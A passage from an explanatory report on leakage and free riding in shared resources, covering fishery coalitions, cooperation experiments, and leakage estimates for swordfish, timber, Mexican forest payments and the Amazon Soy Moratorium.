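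In *The New Member Problem in the Cooperative Management of the Northern Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, Pintassilgo estimated how serious this would be for one valuable fish. His simulation of the eastern Atlantic stock had three groups of members: the European Union, other coastal states, and distant-water nations, whose fleets fish far from home. The stock was badly depleted at the start. With catches capped at 40,000 tonnes a year as a precaution, the most profitable plan was to stop fishing for five years and then catch the full amount every year. Over 50 years, this plan was worth about $2,420 million in present value, with later earnings discounted at 4% a year. If the members competed from the start instead, they would earn about $18 million in total.

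He then let new distant-water fleets join after the five years. They received part of the quota for longlines, which are fishing lines with many baited hooks. The existing distant-water nations had the most to lose, since they took 59% of the longline catch.

| Present value for the existing distant-water nations, in $ million | Seen from before the fishing stop | Seen from after it |
|---|---|---|
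| Cooperation breaks down | 30 | 386 |
| Cooperation, no new members | 503 | 635 |
| New members get 30% of the longline quota | 352 | 445 |
| New members get 50% | 252 | 318 |
| New members get 90% | 50 | 64 |

Before the fishing stop, the prospect of new members does not threaten the agreement. There are so few fish to compete for that the distant-water nations would prefer to cooperate even if newcomers were going to take 90% of the longline quota. Five years later, the stock has recovered as planned. Because there are now plenty of fish to compete for, the distant-water nations would do better to abandon the agreement if newcomers took more than about 39% of the longline quota.

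The European Union would never reach that point, since even at 90% it would get $1,461 million with cooperation and $833 million without it. But Pintassilgo assumes that if one member breaks away, the others stop cooperating too, so the agreement lasts only as long as its most exposed member wants it to. This assumption is harsher than the one in the model of fisheries organisations, where the rest could carry on as a smaller coalition. In the western Atlantic, where the stock is much smaller and the other members are the United States and Canada, the tipping point is again between 30% and 50%.

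Pintassilgo tested two remedies that coastal states had suggested during the UN negotiations. Under transferable membership, the existing members own the whole quota and a newcomer has to buy its share from one of them. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent right to catch 1% of the total by longline would cost about $26.6 million. Members are paid for the quota they give up, and a newcomer buys only if it can fish at least as profitably as the seller. Pintassilgo concludes that this would protect the agreement fully. He raises the objection that the first members get a valuable right for nothing while everyone after them has to pay, and suggests basing the initial shares on past catches and including other coastal states with a stake in the fishery. The scheme works only if fleets that refuse to buy can't fish without a quota.

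The other remedy is a waiting period, in which a new member has joined but may not fish yet. Suppose newcomers will receive a quarter of the longline quota. Without a wait, this costs the existing distant-water nations $126 million at a 4% discount rate. A five-year wait saves them $26 million of that, and the newcomers still keep 79% of what they would have gained by fishing immediately. At a 20% discount rate, the newcomers keep only 30%, because they value future profits less. A delay makes joining less attractive but does not remove the reason to join, and Pintassilgo does not regard it as a lasting solution.

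### What people do in experiments

These models assume that users care only about their own earnings and keep a promise only when doing so increases those earnings. Laboratory experiments test this assumption by having people play similar games for money. Participants cooperate more than the models predict in some cases and less in others.

People who can all talk to one another cooperate far more than the models predict. Ostrom, Gardner and Walker (1994) gave each participant tokens to divide between a market that paid a fixed return and a shared market that worked like a fishery, where each token invested lowered the average return for everybody. They scored each group by the share of the maximum possible surplus it captured from the shared market. After ten rounds in silence, participants could talk face to face before every round, but their promises were not binding. Groups with 10 tokens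 per person captured 99% of the maximum when they could talk, against 34% in experiments without communication. With 25 tokens per person, which allowed more overuse, the figures were 73% and 21%.

Eight users acting separately would capture about 40%, by the formula for the ten-user game. People who could not talk to each other did somewhat worse. They tended to invest more and more until returns fell, pull back, and then start again. According to the standard theory, talking should have changed nothing, because each person still earned more by breaking an agreement.

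In *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, a follow-up by Schmitt, Swope and Walker (2000), only six of the eight users could talk to each other. The other two were outsiders. The experiment had three versions. In the first, random draws determined what the outsiders invested. In the second and third, the outsiders were real people in a separate room who had no contact with the six or with each other, and the two versions differed in how much the outsiders were allowed to invest in the shared market. The six didn't know how the outsiders would react or exactly how much each member of their own group had invested.

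Schmitt and colleagues identified three problems. Outsiders changed their own investments in response to the group's restraint, causing leakage as in the ten-user game. Members broke their agreements more often when monitoring was imperfect and they could blame the overuse on outsiders. Groups also expected these difficulties, so they had trouble agreeing on a rule.

The models above don't include the second problem. Outsiders can do damage even if they never react to the rule, because nobody can tell whether outsiders or members depleted the resource. The version with random draws is useful here because the draws don't depend on anyone's restraint. A real fishery has the same problem whenever members can count the fish but not each other's catches.

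On the third problem, the groups had good reason to hesitate. In the simple game, if six users acted as one while two outsiders remained free, the surplus of all eight would rise from 40% to 75% of the maximum. But the six users' own surplus would fall from 30% to 25% of the maximum.

Other experiments use public goods games, in which people contribute to a shared good instead of limiting their use of a shared resource. Sandler and Arce, whose work Finus and colleagues discuss, proved that the two problems are formally equivalent but suspected that governments find it easier to act together than to give up rights together. If so, public goods experiments may overstate how well governments would cooperate on fishing limits.

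Fairness, as well as profit, can affect whether users join. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2006), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let players create an institution that punishes free riders. In theory, players who care only about money may create one that binds only some of them. Kosfeld and colleagues found that groups frequently formed institutions, and the 2009 journal version, which has the same title, emphasises the role of fairness in the process. Fairness could make partial regimes in particular harder to form. A player who minds seeing others benefit for free may reject a profitable agreement because it exempts some players, and prefer an agreement that covers everyone or no agreement at all.

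Making membership less demanding doesn't necessarily bring more people in. In an experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, few players joined when members had to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, as theory predicts. The theory also predicts that requiring smaller contributions will make the coalition larger, because players gain less by staying out. But the easier terms did not attract more members, so the coalition just contributed less.

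Most theorists assume that members of a regime will keep to its rules. McEvoy and colleagues point out that a "stable" coalition is stable only in its membership. A country might join a treaty to help bring it into force and then ignore it.

They therefore added an enforcer to the public goods game, at the members' expense. Each member pays x to fund random audits, and each unit of money raises the chance that a given member is audited by α. A member caught not contributing pays a fine f. Breaking the promise saves c − b, so members comply if the expected fine is at least that large, which requires each of them to pay

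x = (c − b) ÷ (α × f)

A coalition now has to cover this payment as well as the cost of contributing, so it is worthwhile only if s × b ≥ c + x. In the earlier example, with a cost of 10 and a benefit of 3, suppose that the fine is 10 and that each unit of funding raises the chance of an audit by 20 percentage points. Each member then has to pay 3.5 to fund a 70% chance of an audit, which makes the expected fine 7, the same amount a member would save by cheating. Four members would lose money, so the smallest worthwhile coalition has five. In theory, then, costly enforcement leads to more participation and more of the public good, because a coalition needs more members to be worthwhile.

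In the laboratory, however, groups that had to pay for enforcement provided less of the public good, not more, than groups in which compliance was automatic. This was partly because coalitions formed less often when they needed more members, and partly because a significant number of members broke their commitments even though McEvoy and colleagues had set the audits and fines so that compliance paid better. This is the clearest case of people cooperating less than the theory predicts. An expected fine that just outweighs the gain from cheating may be enough in theory, but it leaves no margin for people who misjudge the odds or like to gamble.

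McEvoy and colleagues then required every player to join before a coalition could form. This is more members than the stability conditions allow, since a smaller group could already have made cooperation pay. But coalitions formed much more often, and the groups provided significantly more of the public good. About the same share of members kept their commitments as before. Requiring full participation solved the problem of getting people to join, but McEvoy and colleagues concluded that making members keep their commitments would take stricter enforcement than the theory suggests.

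## What happened in fisheries where some fleets were outside the rules?

Whether a rule binds a fishing boat depends on where the boat is and which flag it flies. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from its shore. On the high seas beyond that line, each boat answers to the country that registered it, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. For example, a state that never joined the 1995 UN agreement on regional fisheries organisations has not promised under it to follow those organisations' rules or stay away from the stocks they manage.

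The Grand Banks off Newfoundland lie partly outside Canada's 200-mile zone. When Canada and the United States declared their 200-mile zones, many foreign fleets began fishing heavily just outside them, as Bailey, Ishimura and colleagues recount in *Present and future allocation approaches for internationally shared fish stocks*. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) set national quotas for the area, but boats from Panama, Chile and Mexico, which were not members, fished there, and several European countries often exceeded their quotas. Members could also lawfully avoid a quota by objecting to it. They objected about ten times a year in the 1980s and 1990s, and a member that objected often then set its own quota.

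Bailey and colleagues call the non-member boats free riders. Their account contains no evidence that leakage also occurred. The area had been overfished for decades, so there may have been little restraint for those boats to take advantage of.

### Pollock in the Donut Hole

The Donut Hole is a patch of high seas of about 50,000 square miles in the middle of the Bering Sea, enclosed by the American and Russian zones. Before 1980, foreign fleets caught most of the North Pacific's pollock, a relative of cod, inside those two zones. American law then gradually forced all foreign boats out of US waters by the mid-1980s. Fleets from Japan, South Korea, Poland and China fished in the Donut Hole instead, where they faced no catch limit.

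Catch figures from NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, show how fast this fishery grew and collapsed.

| Year | Donut Hole, thousand tonnes | Bogoslof region (US), thousand tonnes | Other US waters in the Bering Sea and Aleutians, thousand tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 181 | none recorded | 1,174 |
| 1986 | 1,040 | none recorded | 1,189 |
| 1987 | 1,326 | 377 | 888 |
| 1988 | 1,396 | 88 | 1,259 |
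| 1989 | 1,448 | 36 | 1,245 |
| 1990 | 917 | 152 | 1,534 |
| 1991 | 293 | 265 | 1,296 |
| 1992 | 10 | 0.2 | 1,213 |

The boats that had to leave US waters moved to an open patch that still had plenty of fish. The reassuring result of Costello and colleagues' patch model does not hold in that situation.

Some boats would probably have gone to the central Bering Sea even if the American zone had stayed open. According to Nishimura's *Data Base of the Japanese Pollock Fisheries*, large numbers of pollock turned up there in the late 1970s, and a trawl fishery developed rapidly in the following decade.

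Excluding foreign boats from US waters did not reduce the catch there, because American boats replaced them. The catch was about 1.0 million tonnes in 1980 and 1.2 million in 1984. The rule also helped to create a second fishery outside those waters, but there is no leakage rate to calculate because the catch inside did not fall.

The foreign fleets may also have been free riding on fish that grew up in American waters. The Los Angeles Times (1991) cited estimates that about 80% of the pollock in the Donut Hole came from the waters around Bogoslof Island, in the US zone. The Bogoslof stock had fallen by 75%, and Alaskan officials blamed the foreign fleets. They were mostly right about tonnage, since those fleets took 5.4 million tonnes from the Donut Hole from 1987 to 1991, while catches in the Bogoslof region came to 0.9 million. But the two catches were nearly equal by 1991, so the American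 side was doing little to limit its own catch to save the stock.

*An Empty Donut Hole*, an article in *Ecology and Society*, names overfishing as the main cause of the collapse but says scientists still do not know how the Donut Hole fish were related to other stocks. The charge of free riding depends on whether fleets inside and outside the rules were catching the same fish.

The six countries involved eventually agreed on a moratorium, which began in 1993. The *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources* (1994, reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission) came into force in December 1995. It covered the two coastal states and all four distant-water nations that had built up the fishery.

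The pollock catch had already fallen by 99% between 1989 and 1992, so by then there was almost nothing left to give up. In Pintassilgo's tuna simulation, cooperation was also easiest while the stock was depleted. Fishing has stayed close to zero since, but the pollock have not recovered. Surveys found 1.28 million tonnes in 1991 and 110,000 in 2009, according to later NOAA Fisheries tables. The agreement has therefore never been tested with a full stock, when members would be more tempted to break it.

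### Quotas that add up to too much

A fishery can also fail when every important user takes part in the negotiations. In the 1990s, the countries fishing for blue whiting in the North East Atlantic agreed that they needed to divide the catch, but not on each country's share. They often set their own quotas, and Bailey and colleagues report that these greatly exceeded the recommended total. The countries did not reach a deal until 2005, with considerable help from fishermen's organisations.

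This was a failure to agree. No group had accepted a common limit that others could exploit, so there was neither leakage nor free riding on a rule.

The Pacific hake fishery had the same problem with only two countries. Before 2002 the United States claimed 80% of the catch and Canada 30%, a total of 110%, and the stock was overfished as a result. In 2003 they agreed on 73.88% for the United States and 26.12% for Canada. They did not formally implement the agreement until 2012, but both kept to their shares in the meantime. This fits the coalition models, in which two users can sustain an agreement without an enforcer.

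Even two countries sharing a fishery can come into conflict, however. Before their 1985 salmon treaty, Canada and the United States deliberately overfished in their own waters to stop the other side from getting the fish. The treaty promised each country benefits equal to the production of salmon from its own rivers, but they never agreed on how to measure this. By 1996 Canada estimated that American boats had intercepted about 35 million more fish than Canadian boats had, at a cost to Canada of about 500 million Canadian dollars. The two countries reached a renewed agreement in 1999, after seven years of negotiation.

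Agreements can also fail when fish move. The North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission bases herring shares on how much of the stock is in each party's waters and for how long. After the herring changed their distribution, Norway demanded a larger share, and cooperation broke down in 2003.

Some organisations have brought countries in by loosening the catch limit. When South Korea and Taiwan wanted access to southern bluefin tuna, the commission that manages the stock raised the total allowable catch, despite concerns about the stock. In 2002, the Atlantic tuna commission gave quota to several countries because they wanted to fish, and the total for bluefin was significantly higher than scientists had recommended. Wider coverage reduces the room for leakage, but it doesn't help the fish much if members achieve it by raising the catch limit.

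### Hawaii's swordfish and the turtles

Researchers have tried harder to measure leakage from Hawaii's swordfish closure than from any other fishery case, and it is also the case where the harm per tonne of fish caught matters most. Swordfish boats use longlines, which are lines of baited hooks up to a hundred kilometres long. Crews set them at a shallow depth, where they also hook sea turtles. Following a court order, the US government closed the Hawaiian fishery from April 2001 until spring 2004. Hawaii's average catch fell from 3,054 tonnes a year in 1997–2000 to 253 in 2001–04. Foreign boats fishing on the high seas faced no comparable turtle rules until 2010.

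*Unintended Consequences* (Rausser, Hamilton and colleagues, 2008), a study funded by the Hawaii Longline Association, used American import data to examine whether imports replaced Hawaii's lost swordfish catch. In 2001 the US food regulator had warned consumers about mercury in swordfish, which would have reduced sales even without the closure. But the warning applied to both fresh and frozen fish, and Hawaii sold only fresh. If nobody had replaced Hawaii's catch, fresh consumption should have fallen further than frozen. Fresh consumption fell 23% and frozen fell 24%, which suggests that imports filled the gap.

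The researchers then estimated supply and demand together, with a separate supply equation for each exporting region. Only the central eastern Pacific, off Central America, showed both a plausible response to prices and a significant increase in supply during the closure. They estimated this increase at 1,602 tonnes a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 868 to 2,337. Hawaii's average catch fell by 2,801 tonnes, so the leakage rate was about 57%.

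The result is far worse when counted in turtles. Hawaii's boats had caught 0.17 turtles per tonne of swordfish, while the study's estimate for the central eastern Pacific is 2.0, nearly twelve times as many. Rausser and colleagues conclude that the shift led to 2,882 additional turtle interactions a year, meaning turtles hooked or entangled, whether or not they died. Multiplying the 57% by the ratio of the two catch rates gives a leakage rate of about 670%, or almost seven turtles caught elsewhere for each one spared by Hawaii's boats.

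The estimate of 2.0 turtles per tonne is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 13.3. At the bottom of that range, the foreign boats would have caught fewer turtles per tonne than Hawaii's, and the closure would have helped. The figure is an average of 17 sets of observations that were not meant to be representative. Most came from tests of turtle-friendly hooks, and the testers often left places where they caught few turtles. That would push the average up, although the researchers argue from other Costa Rican data that their figure is, if anything, too low.

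Imports could also have risen without anyone catching more fish, if exporters sent to America what they used to sell elsewhere. The researchers checked this and found that the swordfish catch in the whole eastern Pacific rose from 9,445 tonnes a year before the closure to 16,939 during it. But that increase is more than two and a half times Hawaii's entire loss, so most of it must have had another cause.

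Chan and Pan (2016), in *Spillover Effects of Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection*, examined catches in the North and Central Pacific. They fitted a trend to the foreign catch from 1991 to 2000, when it was growing by 617 tonnes a year, and extended it to 2012 to estimate what foreign boats would have caught without the closure. They then compared the foreign catch's departures from this trend with the US catch. For each tonne less that American boats caught, foreign boats caught 1.01 tonnes more than the trend predicted, so leakage was about 100%.

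The averages give roughly the same result. During the closure, the foreign catch was about 5,500 tonnes a year higher than in the four years before. The trend accounts for about 2,500 tonnes of that increase, leaving 3,000, while the US catch fell by 2,800. But this method attributes anything else that raised foreign catches after 2000 to the US cut, and a trend based on ten years of data is a weak basis for predicting the next twelve.

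Scorse, Richards and King (2017), in *The Market Transfer Effect in the Hawaiian Longline Fishery*, argue that foreign swordfish catches rose for reasons other than the restrictions on Hawaii's fleet. Mad cow disease had turned Europeans from beef to fish. Spain's fishing industry received about $2.4 billion in subsidies between 2000 and 2006, and 50 large new vessels joined its fleet. Scorse and colleagues think Spain probably caught much of the extra swordfish that America imported through Panama, and would have caught it anyway. The environmental law group Earthjustice funded an earlier version of the paper, so both sides of this dispute have had interested sponsors.

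Scorse and colleagues add that Pacific swordfish mostly stay in their own part of the ocean, so fish that Hawaii's boats left in the north would not have reached Spanish boats in the south-east. This is a good objection to leakage through the freed resource, but it doesn't rule out leakage through the market, because a shortage in American shops can raise the price a Spanish crew gets, whichever stock it fishes. The Spanish explanation also accounts for little of the pattern Chan and Pan found further north. There, Scorse and colleagues point to Taiwan, whose tuna fleet had grown and was catching swordfish by accident, and to the Philippines, whose small boats used hand lines close to shore.

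Both sides cite the reopening of Hawaii's fishery, but it is weak evidence for either, because American boats as a whole did not catch more afterwards. Hawaii's catch recovered to 1,534 tonnes a year, but the catch on the rest of the US Pacific coast fell from 1,794 to 476, partly because a new rule sent boats that had moved to California back to Hawaii. The US Pacific total was 2,047 tonnes a year during the closure and 2,010 after it, so foreign fleets had no new American fish to compete with. Scorse and colleagues argue that foreign catches should have fallen after the reopening if the closure had pushed them up, and they kept rising. Chan and Pan point out that American imports of fresh swordfish fell by 2,256 tonnes a year, as the earlier study had predicted, but this was most likely because Americans were eating less swordfish.

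The amount of leakage is therefore unsettled. Foreign boats probably replaced some of the lost catch, given how closely imports filled the gap, but the 57% and 100% estimates both rest on strong assumptions about what foreign fleets would have done otherwise. The effect on turtles depends as much on which boats replaced the catch as on how much they replaced.

| Boats | Turtles caught per tonne of swordfish |
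|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1994–2001 | 0.17 |
| Hawaii, 2005–2012, with new gear | about 0.01 |
| Foreign fleets in the North and Central Pacific, implied by Chan and Pan's figures for 2012 | about 0.08 |
| Central eastern Pacific, Rausser and colleagues' estimate | 2.0 |

The closure did far more harm than good if boats in the central eastern Pacific took over and caught as many turtles as Rausser and colleagues estimate, but it may have helped if the fleets that Chan and Pan studied took over. Even if those fleets replaced every tonne of Hawaii's lost catch, the leakage rate measured in turtles would be about 47%, because Hawaii's old gear hooked twice as many turtles per tonne as they did. This comparison is rough because it combines rates from different years and different kinds of fishing, but it shows that foreign boats were not necessarily worse than the ones the closure stopped.

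The fleets that replaced Hawaii's boats catch turtles at a higher rate than Hawaii's boats have since their fishery reopened. On reopening, Hawaii's crews had to use circle hooks, which are harder for a turtle to swallow, and bait them with fish instead of squid. The fishery also had a cap on turtle interactions and an observer on every boat. Its catch rate fell by 90% for loggerhead turtles and 83% for leatherbacks. Closing the reformed fishery, with the same one-for-one replacement, would now lead to other fleets catching about six turtles for each one the closure spared.

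Chan and Pan calculated that if Hawaii's fleet went back to its historical peak of 5,500 longline sets a year, from about 1,400, it would displace enough foreign fishing to reduce turtle interactions in the region from 2,270 a year to 2,010. If all the other fleets caught as few turtles per tonne as Hawaii's, the number would drop to 392. Getting the other fleets to copy Hawaii's gear would therefore prevent about seven times as many interactions as letting Hawaii's fleet fish more.

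### New England's idle boats

The swordfish researchers had only national totals, but Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2014), in *Spillovers in Regional Fisheries Management*, could follow individual fishermen. Regional councils manage fishing in US federal waters, and in May 2010 the New England council introduced a new system for cod, haddock and other groundfish. Most fishermen joined one of 17 cooperatives, called sectors, which each received a share of the total catch. A sector could let its most efficient boats do the fishing and divide the profits. That left other boats idle, and many of them already had permits for species further south in the Mid-Atlantic.

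The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in New England fishermen's landings of Mid-Atlantic species after May 2010 and subtracted the change over the same period for Mid-Atlantic fishermen who had never landed groundfish. This removes the effects of weather, prices and the economy, provided that the two groups' landings would otherwise have followed parallel trends. To test that assumption, the researchers repeated the calculation on the years before 2010 as if the system had started in 2008. An apparent effect before the system existed would be evidence against the assumption.

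Sector members whose boats were inactive in New England landed 1,296 pounds (588 kg) more of Mid-Atlantic species every four months than they would have without the new system, a result that passed the test. If that average applied to all 448 inactive members in 2011, the extra catch was roughly 790 tonnes a year. Sector members as a whole earned $5,050 more from these species every four months, a result that also passed.

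The other results are less clear than those two figures suggest. The inactive members' earnings did not rise significantly, and the increase in pounds for all sector members failed the false-start test. The effect was clearest for summer flounder and scup, which boats catch with the same trawls as groundfish and can sell to similar buyers. The study found no effect on monkfish. The researchers ran 36 versions of the analysis, of which about two would be expected to look significant by chance. More than two did, but the researchers say the evidence is not consistent across the ways of measuring spillover. In the journal version, *Spillovers in regional fisheries management*, Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2016) still conclude that the programme caused spillover into the Mid-Atlantic.

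The study calls this leakage, but the boats that moved belonged to members, so under the definitions used here it is a shift in the members' own activity. The move may not have taken any more fish from the sea either. The Mid-Atlantic species in the study have a total allowable catch, and where boats already catch all of it, any fish a New England boat lands is one a local boat can't. In that case, the whole loss fell on local fishermen. The Mid-Atlantic council knew the new system was coming and could have capped the newcomers' share beforehand, as Alaska's council has done in several fisheries, but it chose not to.

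## How much leakage has been measured in forests, oil fields, groundwater and carbon?

The swordfish estimates differed mainly because nobody could observe what foreign fleets would have caught without the closure. Studies of other resources have the same problem. Researchers usually compare the regulated place with a similar one that the rule doesn't cover, but leakage may change what happens there too.

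Suppose that two districts would each lose 100 hectares of forest a year. A rule in the first district cuts its clearing to 70 hectares, and half of the missing 30 moves to the second district, which now clears 115. A researcher who compares the two finds a gap of 45 hectares and credits the rule with saving that much. The first district really cut its clearing by 30 hectares, and the two together lost only 15 hectares less than they would have. If all the leakage ends up in an equally large comparison area, then

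measured saving = members' cut × (1 + leakage rate)

true net saving = members' cut × (1 − leakage rate)

At a leakage rate of 50%, the comparison overstates the net saving threefold.

A more distant comparison area avoids this error but can hide the leakage. If the extra 15 hectares of clearing were spread over 100 districts that sell to the same buyers, each would clear 0.15 hectares more, which is too little to notice. The researcher would correctly measure the 30-hectare reduction in clearing but find no leakage, although the leakage rate would still be 50%.

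Tests near a boundary can also miss leakage to distant places. *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* compares clearing just inside and just outside the areas that Indonesia's 2011 moratorium protected. Clearing was somewhat higher outside in every year after 2013, but it had also been higher in some years before the moratorium, and the difference was never statistically significant. This is decent evidence that loggers and planters didn't just move next door, but it provides little evidence about whether a plantation company on another island expanded to meet the same demand. Researchers need a market model to estimate that, and the result depends on which model they use.

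### Timber from the Pacific Northwest

In the 1990s the US government sharply restricted logging in the old-growth national forests of the Pacific Northwest, largely to protect endangered species such as the northern spotted owl. The harvest from public land there fell by about 85% in ten years. In *Federal timber restrictions, interregional spillovers, and the impact on US softwood markets*, Wear and Murray (2004) fitted a model of the softwood lumber market to past data and used it to simulate the effect of the restrictions. They estimated that the restrictions raised lumber prices by roughly 15% in the mid-1990s, which gave other forest owners a reason to cut more.

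Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004) converted these results into leakage rates in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*. From 1990 to 1995, the federal harvest in the West was about 2.1 billion board feet a year lower (a board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick).

| Area counted | Extra harvest, million board feet a year | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Private land in the US West | 895 | 43% |
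| All of the United States | 1,195 | 58% |
| United States and Canada | 1,745 | 84% |

The leakage rate nearly doubles between the first row and the last, only because the last row covers a larger area. A study limited to the region would have missed half of the leakage.

Outsiders profited, as they did in the ten-user game. Wear and Murray found that landowners with timber to sell gained in every region, as did sawmills in the South and in Canada. Western sawmills and all lumber buyers lost.

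Murray and colleagues also give a formula for this kind of leakage. If the protected wood and the other wood are interchangeable,

leakage rate = e ÷ (e + d × (1 + φ))

Here e is the percentage by which other suppliers increase their harvest when the price rises by 1%, d is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases, and φ is the protected harvest divided by everyone else's. Leakage is high when suppliers respond strongly to the price and buyers hardly respond. American lumber buyers hardly respond at all. With e at 0.46 and d at only 0.06, the formula gives 87%, close to the 84% in the table. (The match is less impressive than it looks, since both numbers come from Wear and Murray's model.)

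All of these rates are measured in wood. Rates measured in carbon can be very different, because an old forest in Oregon holds more carbon per hectare than a young pine plantation in the South. Murray and colleagues simulated this with a model of American farming and forestry. When they set aside about 100,000 acres of old growth on the wet western side of the Pacific Northwest, only 16% of the carbon saving leaked, because much of the logging moved to forests with less carbon. When they set aside 660,000 acres in the south-central states, logging moved toward forests with more carbon, and 68% of the saving leaked.

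Their other simulations gave an even wider range of results. Protecting forest around the Great Lakes from conversion to farmland achieved very little, with leakage above 90% where the rule also banned logging. In the Corn Belt, protecting forest but allowing logging gave a rate of −4%, perhaps because higher timber prices led other owners to invest in their woods, though Murray and colleagues warn against reading much into a single small number. Paying farmers to plant trees had leakage of roughly 20% to 40%. Leakage fell to between 7% and 17% when the payments came with a charge for clearing existing forest anywhere in the country, because landowners could no longer clear forest for free while others planted trees.

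### Mexico's payments to landowners

Mexico pays landowners to keep their forest standing. Owners who joined in 2004 received about $27 to $36 a hectare each year under five-year contracts. Owners can enrol only part of their land, and the programme does not restrict what they do with the rest.

Alix-Garcia, Shapiro and Sims (2012), in *Forest Conservation and Slippage*, compared enrolled land with similar land whose owners had applied but were turned down or joined later. This is a better comparison than randomly chosen neighbouring land, because all the owners had wanted to take part. From 2003 to 2006, the comparison land lost 2.4% of its area to clearing. The programme cut that by about 1.2 percentage points, or half.

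They then checked the same communities' other land. On average, extra clearing there cancelled only about 4% of the programme's benefit. In the poorest quarter of communities, however, it outweighed the benefit, so the leakage rate was above 100%. In the richest quarter, clearing on the other land also decreased.

The result for poor communities is less surprising given the areas involved. A typical community had enrolled about 800 hectares and kept about 7,000 outside the programme. A 1.2-point reduction on the enrolled land saves just under 10 hectares, and an increase of 0.14 points on the rest would cancel that. Alix-Garcia and colleagues estimate increases of 0.9 to 1.8 points where poverty was very high.

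They suspect that the payments themselves caused the extra clearing. A household that can't get a loan may want to farm more land but lack the money for seed and fertilizer, and a conservation payment provides it. Clearing rose mainly in places with no commercial bank, which fits this explanation, but such places tend to be poor and differ from richer ones in many other ways. If the explanation is right, the leakage came from how Mexico paid people not to clear land, rather than from their leaving that land uncleared.

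Under the definitions used here, a community that clears its own unenrolled land is a member shifting its activity, like the New England fishermen who went south. Alix-Garcia and colleagues also looked for true leakage to other owners through local prices. In remote areas with few roads and a lot of enrolled land nearby, clearing was 1.1 percentage points higher than in areas with less enrolment, where it averaged 1.3%. They found no such increase where roads were good. Leakage from well-connected areas may be no lower, because roads let a price change spread across the whole country, where nobody can detect it. Alix-Garcia and colleagues call this test inconclusive, because areas with high enrolment may have been different to begin with.

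### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the companies that handled 90% of the soy trade in the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land. Brazilian law lets an Amazon landowner clear up to 20% of a property, but farmers who did so would now struggle to sell soy grown on that land.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, separated the moratorium's effect from that of several government policies that began at about the same time. They compared land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, both in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, which the moratorium didn't cover. In the Amazon, annual clearing fell by 0.98 percentage points more on suitable land than on unsuitable land. Part of this might have happened without the moratorium, because clearing on suitable land also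 fell relative to unsuitable land in the Cerrado, by 0.42 points. From both comparisons, they estimated that the moratorium reduced clearing by 0.66 points a year. That is a fall of 35%, or 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, with a margin of error of 9,000 either way.

This design can produce the same error as the two-district example. If soy farmers moved to the Cerrado, or cattle ranchers moved to Amazon land where soy won't grow, clearing in the comparison areas would rise and the moratorium would look more effective than it was. Heilmayr and colleagues tested for this and, according to the University of California's Bren School, saw little evidence that the agreement pushed clearing into the nearby Cerrado, though the risk remains a concern.

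Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) simulated world agricultural markets in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*. In their model, the moratorium prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing in the Amazon from 2011 to 2016, but 53% of that clearing reappeared elsewhere in Brazil and 3% abroad. The net reduction in clearing was 180,000 hectares, or 44% of the gross reduction.

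The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since a border test can miss clearing that the market spreads over a whole country. But Villoria and colleagues simulated the leakage rather than observing it. PROFOR, a World Bank forest programme, argues in a policy brief that market leakage is unlikely, because farmers had so much old pasture to plant that the agreement never held back soy production. Soy output did keep growing, from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the Bren School. The argument's weak point is that ranchers may clear forest to replace pasture planted with soy, which Heilmayr and colleagues list among the ways the agreement could leak.

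Although 90% of the traders joined the agreement, it leaked this much because a farmer who can't sell soy from cleared land can still raise cattle on it. The agreement also covered only the Amazon. In the simulation, it protected only 10% of Brazil's forests, those in districts where the signatories bought at least three quarters of the soy. Villoria and colleagues also simulated wider rules.

| Who refuses soy from newly cleared land | Share of Brazil's forests covered | Leakage within Brazil | Net forest saved worldwide, hectares |
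|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the moratorium | 10% | 53% | 180,000 |
| All companies with voluntary pledges | 13% | 47% | 288,000 |
| All companies that export to the EU | 15% | 43% | 398,000 |

Leakage abroad stayed near 3% in all of these cases. Brazil's main competitor in the Chinese soy market is the United States, where farmers could grow the replacement soy on existing farmland. Villoria and colleagues caution that leakage abroad would be higher for palm oil, because oil palms grow in the same climates as tropical forest.

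The last row of the table assumes that a company selling to Europe would buy only deforestation-free soy for all its markets, because keeping two kinds of soy apart is expensive. In Superinteressante's *Fim de “moratória da soja” ameaça a Amazônia*, Tiago Reis of WWF Brasil predicts that the market will split instead, with deforestation-free soy going to Europe and unchecked soy going to Brazilian and Asian buyers. If so, Europe could buy the soy that already grows on old farmland, and no forest would be saved.

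The moratorium has largely collapsed, for reasons other than leakage. Soy-growing states passed laws that took tax benefits away from participating companies, and the major traders withdrew in January 2026, as AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) reports. In August the Supreme Court upheld those laws but also ruled that the agreement was constitutional. Brazil's competition authority, which had been investigating the agreement as a possible buyers' boycott, closed the case for good on 7 October, according to the law firm Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026). The traders are therefore free to rejoin, but the president of their association told reporters this was unlikely, according to Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental*.

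Researchers from universities, WWF Brasil and Greenpeace Brasil estimate that the end of the Soy Moratorium could lead to 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing in the Amazon over ten years, according to Agência Brasil's *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (2026). The loss for Brazil as a whole could be smaller, because if the moratorium had been pushing some clearing to other regions, part of that clearing should now return to the Amazon.

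### Oil that drains across property lines

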